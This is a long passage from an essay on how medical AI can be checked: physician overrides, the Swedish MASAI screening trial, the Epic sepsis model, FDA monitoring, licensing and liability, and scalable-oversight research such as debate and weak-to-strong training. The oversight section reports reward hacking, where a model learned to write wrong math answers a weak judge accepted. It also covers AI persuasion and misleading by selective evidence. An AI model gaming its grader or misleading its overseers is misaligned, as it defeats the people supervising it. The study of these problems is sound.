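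Emanuel and his coauthors draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. They argue that in tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone will soon provide better care than physicians using AI, and that having people correct the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Two of them, the investor Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla, work in industries that stand to gain if they are right. The arithmetic supports their argument when the AI is much more accurate than the physician and both have the same information.

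In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99 percent of physicians said they should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied to the *JAMA* article that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and requires human judgment and intuition. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that physicians can tell when the AI is wrong.

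The best reason to think a physician can catch a more accurate AI's errors is that physicians often know things about the patient that the AI does not. Most comparisons that favor AI give it and the physician the same written case. In a clinic, someone first has to notice what belongs in the case. The patient may have stopped taking a drug that is still on the medication list, or may be chatting easily on the phone despite an alarming oxygen reading. An AI that hasn't been given such a fact can make an error that is obvious to the person in the room.

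A physician is well placed to catch this kind of error. Suppose the AI is 90 percent accurate, so it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them happen because it lacks a fact the physician knows. The physician overrides the AI only when they can name such a fact. If they correct 25 of the 30 errors and wrongly override 5 correct answers, accuracy rises to 92 percent. Accuracy would fall to about 80 percent if they overrode the AI whenever they disagreed with it.

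The physician may also handle unusual cases better than the AI. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that in Xu's study, the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image showed atypical symptoms or unrelated features. A physician may therefore have more reason to doubt the AI when an image looks strange than when they see nothing wrong in it.

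A physician who knows a fact the AI lacks can often enter it and run the case again instead of overriding the AI. The physician's advantage therefore shrinks as AI systems gain access to more of the record and start to question patients themselves. But more information doesn't always help the AI. In the skin-lesion study, the version of PanDerm that also received ordinary photographs and patient details scored 66.3 percent, 6 points below the version that received only magnified images. A physician's sense that a patient looks unwell may also be hard to enter, except as a statement that the physician is worried.

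The endocrinologist evaluating the thyroid nodule might know that an ultrasound five years ago showed the same cyst at the same size. If the AI didn't have that scan, its warning deserves much less weight, and the doctor can cite the scan in the chart for a colleague to check. If the AI had the scan and still flagged the nodule as suspicious, the doctor has only an impression that it looks harmless. Whether to act on that impression depends on how often the doctor has been right in past disagreements with the AI, which few doctors have had a chance to find out.

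## Can trials, monitoring and licences hold medical AI to account?

A hospital can oversee an AI system by counting its errors afterwards and acting on the count, instead of having to catch each error individually. This works only where there is ground truth, a later or independent finding, such as a biopsy, that shows whether each judgment was right. Breast screening is a good place to try it, because most missed cancers are eventually found.

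### A trial with 100,000 women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

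*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading. The researchers asked them to call back every woman in the riskiest 1 percent unless the alarm was obviously false.

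The researchers used pathology reports on tissue samples to determine who had cancer. They then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

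| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of other women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings.

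The rate of interval cancers, the main outcome, was 12 percent lower with AI. Chance could easily explain the difference, because the plausible range runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents it as a reduction due to AI. The researchers aimed to show only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and the result narrowly met that standard.

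The difference in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least that long. Some may never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade growths still confined to the milk ducts. This suggests that many were dangerous cancers found early. The next screening round should help to show how many, because cancers found early in this round cannot turn up in that one.

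### Why nobody had to understand the software

None of these results depends on knowing how Transpara arrives at a score. Women were assigned to the AI group at random, so the two groups should have differed only in how radiologists read their mammograms. Pathologists and the cancer registry determined which women had cancer. If the scores had been worthless, single readings would have missed more cancers, and researchers would have seen this in the count even without knowing why the scores failed.

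The trial tested radiologists using the software, so its result applies to the two together. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists. The trial also covered one version of the software, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, and the researchers rightly counted those women in the AI group, because a hospital using the software would have such failures too.

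Results from ordinary practice are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results. A British trial with 700,000 women will test a bolder use, replacing the second reader with software (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

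The MASAI trial took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to its final result. A company can replace its software several times in that period, so a hospital also needs a way to monitor the version it is using.

### A million mammograms a year

A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year needs nearly four years to read the 19,000 or so that make a useful track record. An AI system that reads a million a year passes that number in a week, but the cancers it misses may still not be found for two years or more.

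A screening program can get an earlier warning by tracking how many cancers it finds. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the system's sensitivity falls from 85 to 75 percent after an update. The program would then find 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1. It would take about 107,000 mammograms, or less than six weeks of screening, to distinguish this drop from chance by the same statistical standard that gave the figure of 19,000. Someone would then have to investigate whether the warning was false, since the program would also find fewer cancers if it had started inviting younger women.

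The same fault does far more harm at scale. A radiologist whose sensitivity is 10 percentage points too low misses 3 extra cancers a year, while a system with the same fault that reads a million mammograms a year misses 600. Reading that many would take 200 radiologists, who would have different weaknesses and could catch some of one another's mistakes. Identical copies of a system miss the same cancers in every hospital, so using one copy to check another achieves nothing. But a company that finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with 200 radiologists.

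A long record is also a poor guide once the system or its patients have changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiration date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurement methods change. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives the extreme example of COVID-19, when models built before the pandemic performed unpredictably, and adds that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use.

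### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis prediction model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis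 whom doctors had been slow to treat with antibiotics.

This model was a regression equation, not a neural network. It was much like the equations researchers fitted to the Plymouth doctors' judgments, but Epic kept it private. One of its cues was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. An outsider who could see the equation might have questioned that cue, but it still took a count of patients to show how badly the model worked.

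Epic disputed the result, but the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Sepsis has no definitive test comparable to a biopsy, so a model's measured accuracy depends on which definition the evaluator uses.

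The model's performance also depends on the hospital. Outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

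In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the original in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

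By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original. As at Bristol, good data had little effect where nobody was required to act on it.

### When a useful warning looks like a mistake

A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to the patient, which makes the model's accuracy hard to measure. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the more harm a model prevents, the less accurate it appears.

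Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone steps in. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80 percent. Nurses act on the alerts and prevent 40 of the 80 from deteriorating. The hospital's records now show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 flagged and 20 not, so sensitivity appears to be 67 percent. The share of alerts that appear correct falls from 40 to 20 percent. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a model whose alerts had helped nurses protect 40 patients.

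The hospital could hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients and score the model on them, but those patients might come to harm. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back:

sensitivity = 1 − (bad outcomes without an alert) ÷ (bad outcomes seen + bad outcomes prevented)

In the example this gives 1 − 20 ÷ (60 + 40), or 80 percent, which is correct. But nobody observes the number prevented, so the hospital has to estimate it from how many more patients got treatment because of the alerts and how well the treatment works. An error in either carries over into the answer. Ansari and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations. They also point out that the share of unflagged patients who stay well, 97.5 percent in the example, needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

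Mammography largely avoids the problem, because a biopsy after an alarm shows whether there was a cancer without preventing it. Results are therefore a much better check on AI that finds disease than on AI that predicts harm someone can still prevent.

### What regulators require after approval

American companies must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This rule suits obvious failures, such as a pump that stops working, but a missed cancer seldom comes with any sign that software was responsible. A single miss is also weak evidence that the software is faulty, since even the AI group in the Swedish trial had 82 interval cancers.

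The FDA relies mostly on advice for continuous monitoring. Its draft guidance on AI devices states that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research that found such plans for only about 9 percent of FDA-approved medical AI. More than 1,600 authorized AI devices are now available, and the FDA has no central system for tracking their performance, though it has just commissioned one (Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*).

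The FDA has more control over companies that want to update their AI without applying again each time. They can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what they will change and how they will test it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises clients that the plan should include monitoring and that they must carry out the changes exactly as planned. Such a plan is a sensible answer to the problem of stale records, because an update has to pass tests that the company chose before it knew the results, but it doesn't help when the patients change while the software stays the same.

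Stricter rules may follow. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices and monitor them after approval, and AI guidance is among its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers would prefer to use their existing quality controls. The endoscope maker Olympus warned the agency against "creating parallel frameworks", according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The European Union already requires medical device makers to collect and review data on their products after sale, and the AI Act will add monitoring duties once its high-risk rules apply.

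### Licensing AI like a practitioner

The FDA approves products for stated uses, while medical boards license people, who must pass exams and work under supervision, and can later lose their licenses. Some people think AI that does a clinician's work should be licensed in a similar way. Eric Bressman and colleagues raised the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state allows it and the FDA has authorized the system.

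Utah is trying a version of supervised practice. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

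Acne is a cautious choice for Nolla's system. The FDA is considering a scale that ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supports this scale in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Nolla's system acts quite independently, but most of its errors should be minor.

A physician who checks this few cases could miss the exceptions, such as a pregnant patient who is prescribed an acne cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6 percent. If the weekly sample is 20 prescriptions and 1 in 100 is wrong, the physician will see a wrong one about every five weeks on average. This is probably enough supervision for acne,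 but it would not be enough for a drug that can kill.

The physician's review shows whether the AI prescribes what a doctor would, not whether the prescription is correct. It is a good test only while the doctor's judgment is better than the AI's.

Other parts of a license carry over less well to AI. Physicians' exam scores modestly predict their patients' survival, presumably because people who know more medicine tend to practice it better. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI, and there is some reason to doubt it. The models that answered about nine in ten licensing-style questions correctly also followed a one-sentence false hint most of the time, which a physician with the same score might not do. A board also assumes that the person it licensed last year is much the same this year. To keep that assumption for AI, it would have to treat each major update as a new applicant and supervise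 its first 100 patients. Companies would resist this, but without it the supervised period would be weak evidence about the version that patients end up using.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose the software gives a mammogram a low score, the one radiologist who reads it sees nothing suspicious, and the woman learns two years later that she has cancer. If she sues the radiologist, an English court would ask whether a responsible body of radiologists would have cleared the same mammogram. It would not need to know why the software gave a low score.

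The same question applies to a physician who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong, but the answer may change as more doctors use the system. While few do, a doctor who gives an unusual treatment on its advice will struggle to find colleagues who would have done the same. Once most doctors rely on it, it will be harder to find colleagues who would have ignored its advice.

Physicians are unsure of their legal position when they use AI. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians planned to rely on their own clinical judgment to protect patients and themselves, but worried that in a busy hospital they would default to the AI. Mansi and Riedl point out that beliefs about the law can distort care. Physicians who expect blame for overriding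 the AI may stop using their own judgment, while those who expect blame whatever they do may ignore the AI. Earlier research they review found that physicians judge their legal risk poorly and that changes in the law hardly affect their perception of it. Legal reform may therefore change physicians' behaviour less than lawmakers hope.

The patient could sue the developer instead. She would normally have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. This is hard because a single miss is weak evidence of a defect and nobody can explain the score. In the United States, approval through the FDA's most demanding route can shield a company from some claims, but most AI devices reach the market by easier routes that give less protection.

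Europe's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient has shown that it is likely. The company then has to prove otherwise, so it bears the risk of selling a system that can't be explained.

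In a lawsuit, opaque software is easier to examine than a physician in one respect, because experts can run the same case through it again if the hospital kept the image and the company kept that version of the software. Regulators could require companies to keep old versions as a condition of approval.

Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that people can use black-box AI accountably without explanations. It separates several meanings of accountability, including responsibility for a decision and redress for the person it harmed. Redress is easier to arrange, since an insurer can pay a patient without anyone knowing why the software failed. But an insurance payment gives nobody much reason to fix the fault.

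Sanctions have to fall on the company, because an algorithm can't respond to them. Lawsuits alone may be too weak. If injured patients won compensation from developers as rarely as they seem to from physicians, about 1 time in 90, a fault that caused 600 missed cancers would lead to about seven payments. Making those payments might cost the company less than looking for the fault. The scale of the harm would make it easier to sue, though, because 600 patients harmed by the same fault can share evidence, while patients harmed by 200 different radiologists would each have to gather their own.

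Regulators can also order a product off the market, which is the closest equivalent to revoking a physician's license. When a board suspends one radiologist, colleagues can cover the work. If a screening program had cut its staff to match the lower reading workload of the AI group in Sweden, losing the software would immediately increase the number of readings it needed by about 80 percent, and it might not have the radiologists to do them. Regulators may therefore hesitate to withdraw a system they know to be faulty.

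## What can check an AI when no human can judge its answer?

In breast screening, people can detect a bad AI system because biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show which women had cancer. Many medical questions never get such an answer. If an AI advises against an operation and the patient lives another six years without it, nobody will learn how long the patient would have lived with it. And if no physician is skilled enough to judge the advice itself, physicians are in the same position as a layperson choosing between doctors.

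In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The question goes back to Plato, who has Socrates wonder whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

### What a novice has to go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- credentials, and ratings from people qualified to assess experts
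- signs that an expert has an interest in one answer
- the experts' track records

A novice can rarely check the arguments directly, because much of what the experts say is technical. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more, and an AI can produce them on any topic.

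Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose an AI reports cancer in 90 percent of patients who have it and 10 percent of those who don't, so its report multiplies the odds of cancer by 9. If a second, independent system of the same quality agrees, the odds are multiplied by 9 again, for a total factor of 81. If the second system is an identical copy, it would have agreed whether or not the patient had cancer, so the total stays at 9. Two systems that learned from much the same data will fall in between. If the second repeats the first's correct reports of cancer 95 percent of the time and its false ones 80 percent of the time, its agreement raises the total only from 9 to about 10.7.

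Credentials depend on examiners who know the right answers. When an AI can answer questions that no human examiner can, other AIs would have to examine it, and someone would then have to vouch for those AIs.

People can still find out who profits from an AI system, which is useful to know. Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company funding. But knowing who profits helps a novice choose between experts only if one of them is free of such interests. Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may have interests that differ from the novice's. A hospital choosing between commercial AI systems faces this problem.

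Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who gets many such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it. Similarly, a patient with no medical knowledge can tell that a treatment has stopped the pain.

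Of the five, the track record works best when every human is a novice, but it requires an outcome that people can recognize in time. Advice to a 40-year-old about preventing dementia may take 35 years to prove right or wrong. When nobody can know what would have happened to one patient otherwise, a randomized trial can still compare groups of patients. But, as with the Swedish screening trial, the company may have replaced the software by the time the results are in.

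Trying to settle the technical question oneself is no better. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that this is unpromising because experts have much more training. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Several of the researchers' proposals are meant to improve on the evidence in Goldman's list.

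### Letting two AIs argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments. A less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI, then picks a winner. If developers train the systems by rewarding the winner, and if a lie is easier to expose than to defend, the systems should learn to argue honestly.

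The method relies on breaking a hard question into smaller ones until the judge can settle one of them. Suppose one AI says that a shadow on a chest scan is a new tumor and the other says it is an old scar. A family doctor may not be able to tell from the shadow's appearance which AI is right. But if the argument depends on whether the shadow was already there in 2019, the doctor can look at a scan from that year.

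*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

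| What the human judges experienced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected some misconceptions, and the single adviser did not. But the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too few to show that 57.6 percent is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, though chance could explain the drop.

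*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate works. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly took what it said on trust. Further rounds of argument made no difference.

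People can check a critic's claim when it points to something specific, such as an input that makes a program fail. A physician could check a claim that a patient's potassium was normal on Tuesday. But if the critic says the texture of the whole breast suggests cancer, a physician who cannot see this has only the critic's word for it.

Debate can also be part of an AI's training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on math problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticize solutions, and let the judge read the criticism, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy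 was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew were correct. The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last of these results.

The critic also had to be restrained, because in early experiments it won nearly every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favored. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can leave a critic too little room to make a complicated point.

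### Is the more persuasive AI right?

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in written conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their own issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

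This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single AI adviser, as most AI users do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judges in earlier experiments who questioned a single human adviser. Many of those judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The experiments made the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. A good medical AI would be wrong much less often, but when it is, people may find its answer very hard to resist.

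Both systems in a debate are equally persuasive, so the outcome depends on whether the one defending the truth has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, which offers some support for such an advantage. But a model that is sincerely mistaken would have the same advantage. Some of Carro's results also point the other way. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones, though the pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

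An AI can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which evidence to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses this problem. In a debate, if one AI mentions only a patient's three normal test results, its opponent can bring up the fourth, abnormal one. This may be the best argument for debate, since a single adviser has no opponent to point out what it left out.

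Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of AI's advantage to the amount of information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Word limits might therefore protect human judges as they protected the AI judge in the math experiments. In a different approach, the two systems cooperate to find the point their disagreement depends on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 percent.

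### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Another proposal accepts that human judgments will contain errors and asks whether an AI can learn from them without copying the errors. Collin Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with one AI in place of the human. They had a weak model label examples, trained a stronger model on those labels, and measured how much of the difference between the two the stronger model made up:

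gap recovered = (student taught by weak model − weak model) ÷ (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60 percent and a stronger student trained on its answers scores 80 percent. If the same student would have scored 90 percent after training on correct answers, it has recovered 20 points of a 30-point gap, or 67 percent. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model could recover a substantial fraction of the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it.

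A student can do better than the labels it learned from. The equations that outperformed Goldberg's psychologists did so by leaving out the random errors in the psychologists' ratings. A student is more likely to copy errors that form a pattern. If doctors miss a disease in 30 percent of patients at random, an AI that learns from their diagnoses may still learn what the disease looks like. But if they miss it in every young woman, the AI will probably learn that young women don't get it.

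*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained by weak teachers still tend to do worse than those trained on correct answers, and that wrong labels given with high confidence do the most damage when the student handles cases unlike its training data.

Recent results also show that it is hard to tell whether a method will work in new conditions. Two researchers at Anthropic spent a week improving existing methods on two small models and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Copies of Claude working as automated researchers then raised this to 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

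Part of this task's appeal was that researchers already have the correct answers, so they can measure success directly. When no human can judge the answers, nobody can calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered.

### Looking for contradictions

Suppose an AI says that a patient has a 12 percent chance of dying within a year and a 9 percent chance of dying within five years. Anyone can see that at least one of these figures is wrong, because everyone who dies within a year also dies within five years.

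*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) looked for contradictions like this in chess programs' ratings of positions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's forecasts of events, and language models' predictions of legal decisions. It found clear contradictions in all three areas. They were rare in ordinary chess positions, but a deliberate search found many more.

The language models in that study are long out of date, but newer ones have a similar problem. In the 2026 tests by Afolabi and colleagues, a one-sentence hint often changed leading models' answers even though the patient's condition was the same. A hospital could detect this change without knowing the right diagnosis.

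An AI's contradictions set a minimum for its error rate. If it answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, in different wording, and contradicts itself on 5, then at least 5 of its 200 answers, or 2.5 percent, are wrong. The other 190 answers could all be right or all be wrong. A program that calls every mammogram normal never contradicts itself but misses every cancer. Goldberg's more consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the rest. A hospital can therefore have reason to reject a system that contradicts itself, but it needs other evidence before trusting one that doesn't.

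### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematicians have a much better method, a program called Lean. It checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows from its rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a famous mathematician, a student or an AI wrote the proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

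In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what a reader still has to check, mainly that the statement Lean checked is the one the paper claims to prove.

Translating a theorem into Lean can go wrong in small ways. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version might allow the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it.

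It is harder to notice when a proof is correct but proves a different statement. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

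Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, while the theorem takes a line or two to state. Other statements take more reading. To confirm what a recent Lean proof about finite simple groups proves, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. This is true for someone who hasn't studied the proof, but they are trusting a checking program that anyone can run and whoever read the statement. They don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. None of the evidence on Goldman's list makes a novice that independent of the expert.

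### Why a diagnosis has no such checker

A proof starts from stated assumptions, and nothing outside them can make it invalid. A diagnosis is a claim about what is happening in a patient's body. Findings make it more or less likely, and a new one can overturn it even if the physician reasoned perfectly from what was known.

A program can check parts of the reasoning, such as whether a dose is right for the patient's weight or whether a patient meets the published criteria for a disease. But it has to take the weight and the findings as given. If the scale was faulty, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the program will approve the wrong dose because the calculation is correct.

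When Lean checks a proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says, which is usually a small part of the work. In medicine, the corresponding task is to confirm that the description fits the patient, which is much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The nearest equivalent to a checker is a test such as a biopsy, whose result doesn't depend on who suspected cancer. But a biopsy can hurt the patient, a pathologist still has to interpret it, and many illnesses, such as sepsis, have no equivalent test.

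### When the answer key is wrong

Without a mechanical checker, people often score an AI against human experts' answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the AI is as good as the experts. It contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day or less. Each has an answer that is hard to guess, usually a number. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than three dollars each on average.

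The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked them and consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

If nobody had rechecked the answers, the benchmark would have understated Astra's ability. The consequences would be worse in training, because rewarding a model for matching the original solutions would teach it to reproduce the specialists' mistakes. The disputed answers were also the most likely to be rechecked. If Astra had made the same mistake as a specialist, both would have seemed right.

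When an AI disagrees with a panel of physicians about a patient who has since recovered, there may be nothing left to examine, whereas physicists can redo a calculation until they agree on where it went wrong. The panel's diagnosis is then treated as correct, and the AI loses a point even if it was right. A system more accurate than the panel would never get a perfect score, and nobody could tell it apart from a slightly worse system than the panel by score alone.

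### Behaving well for the grader

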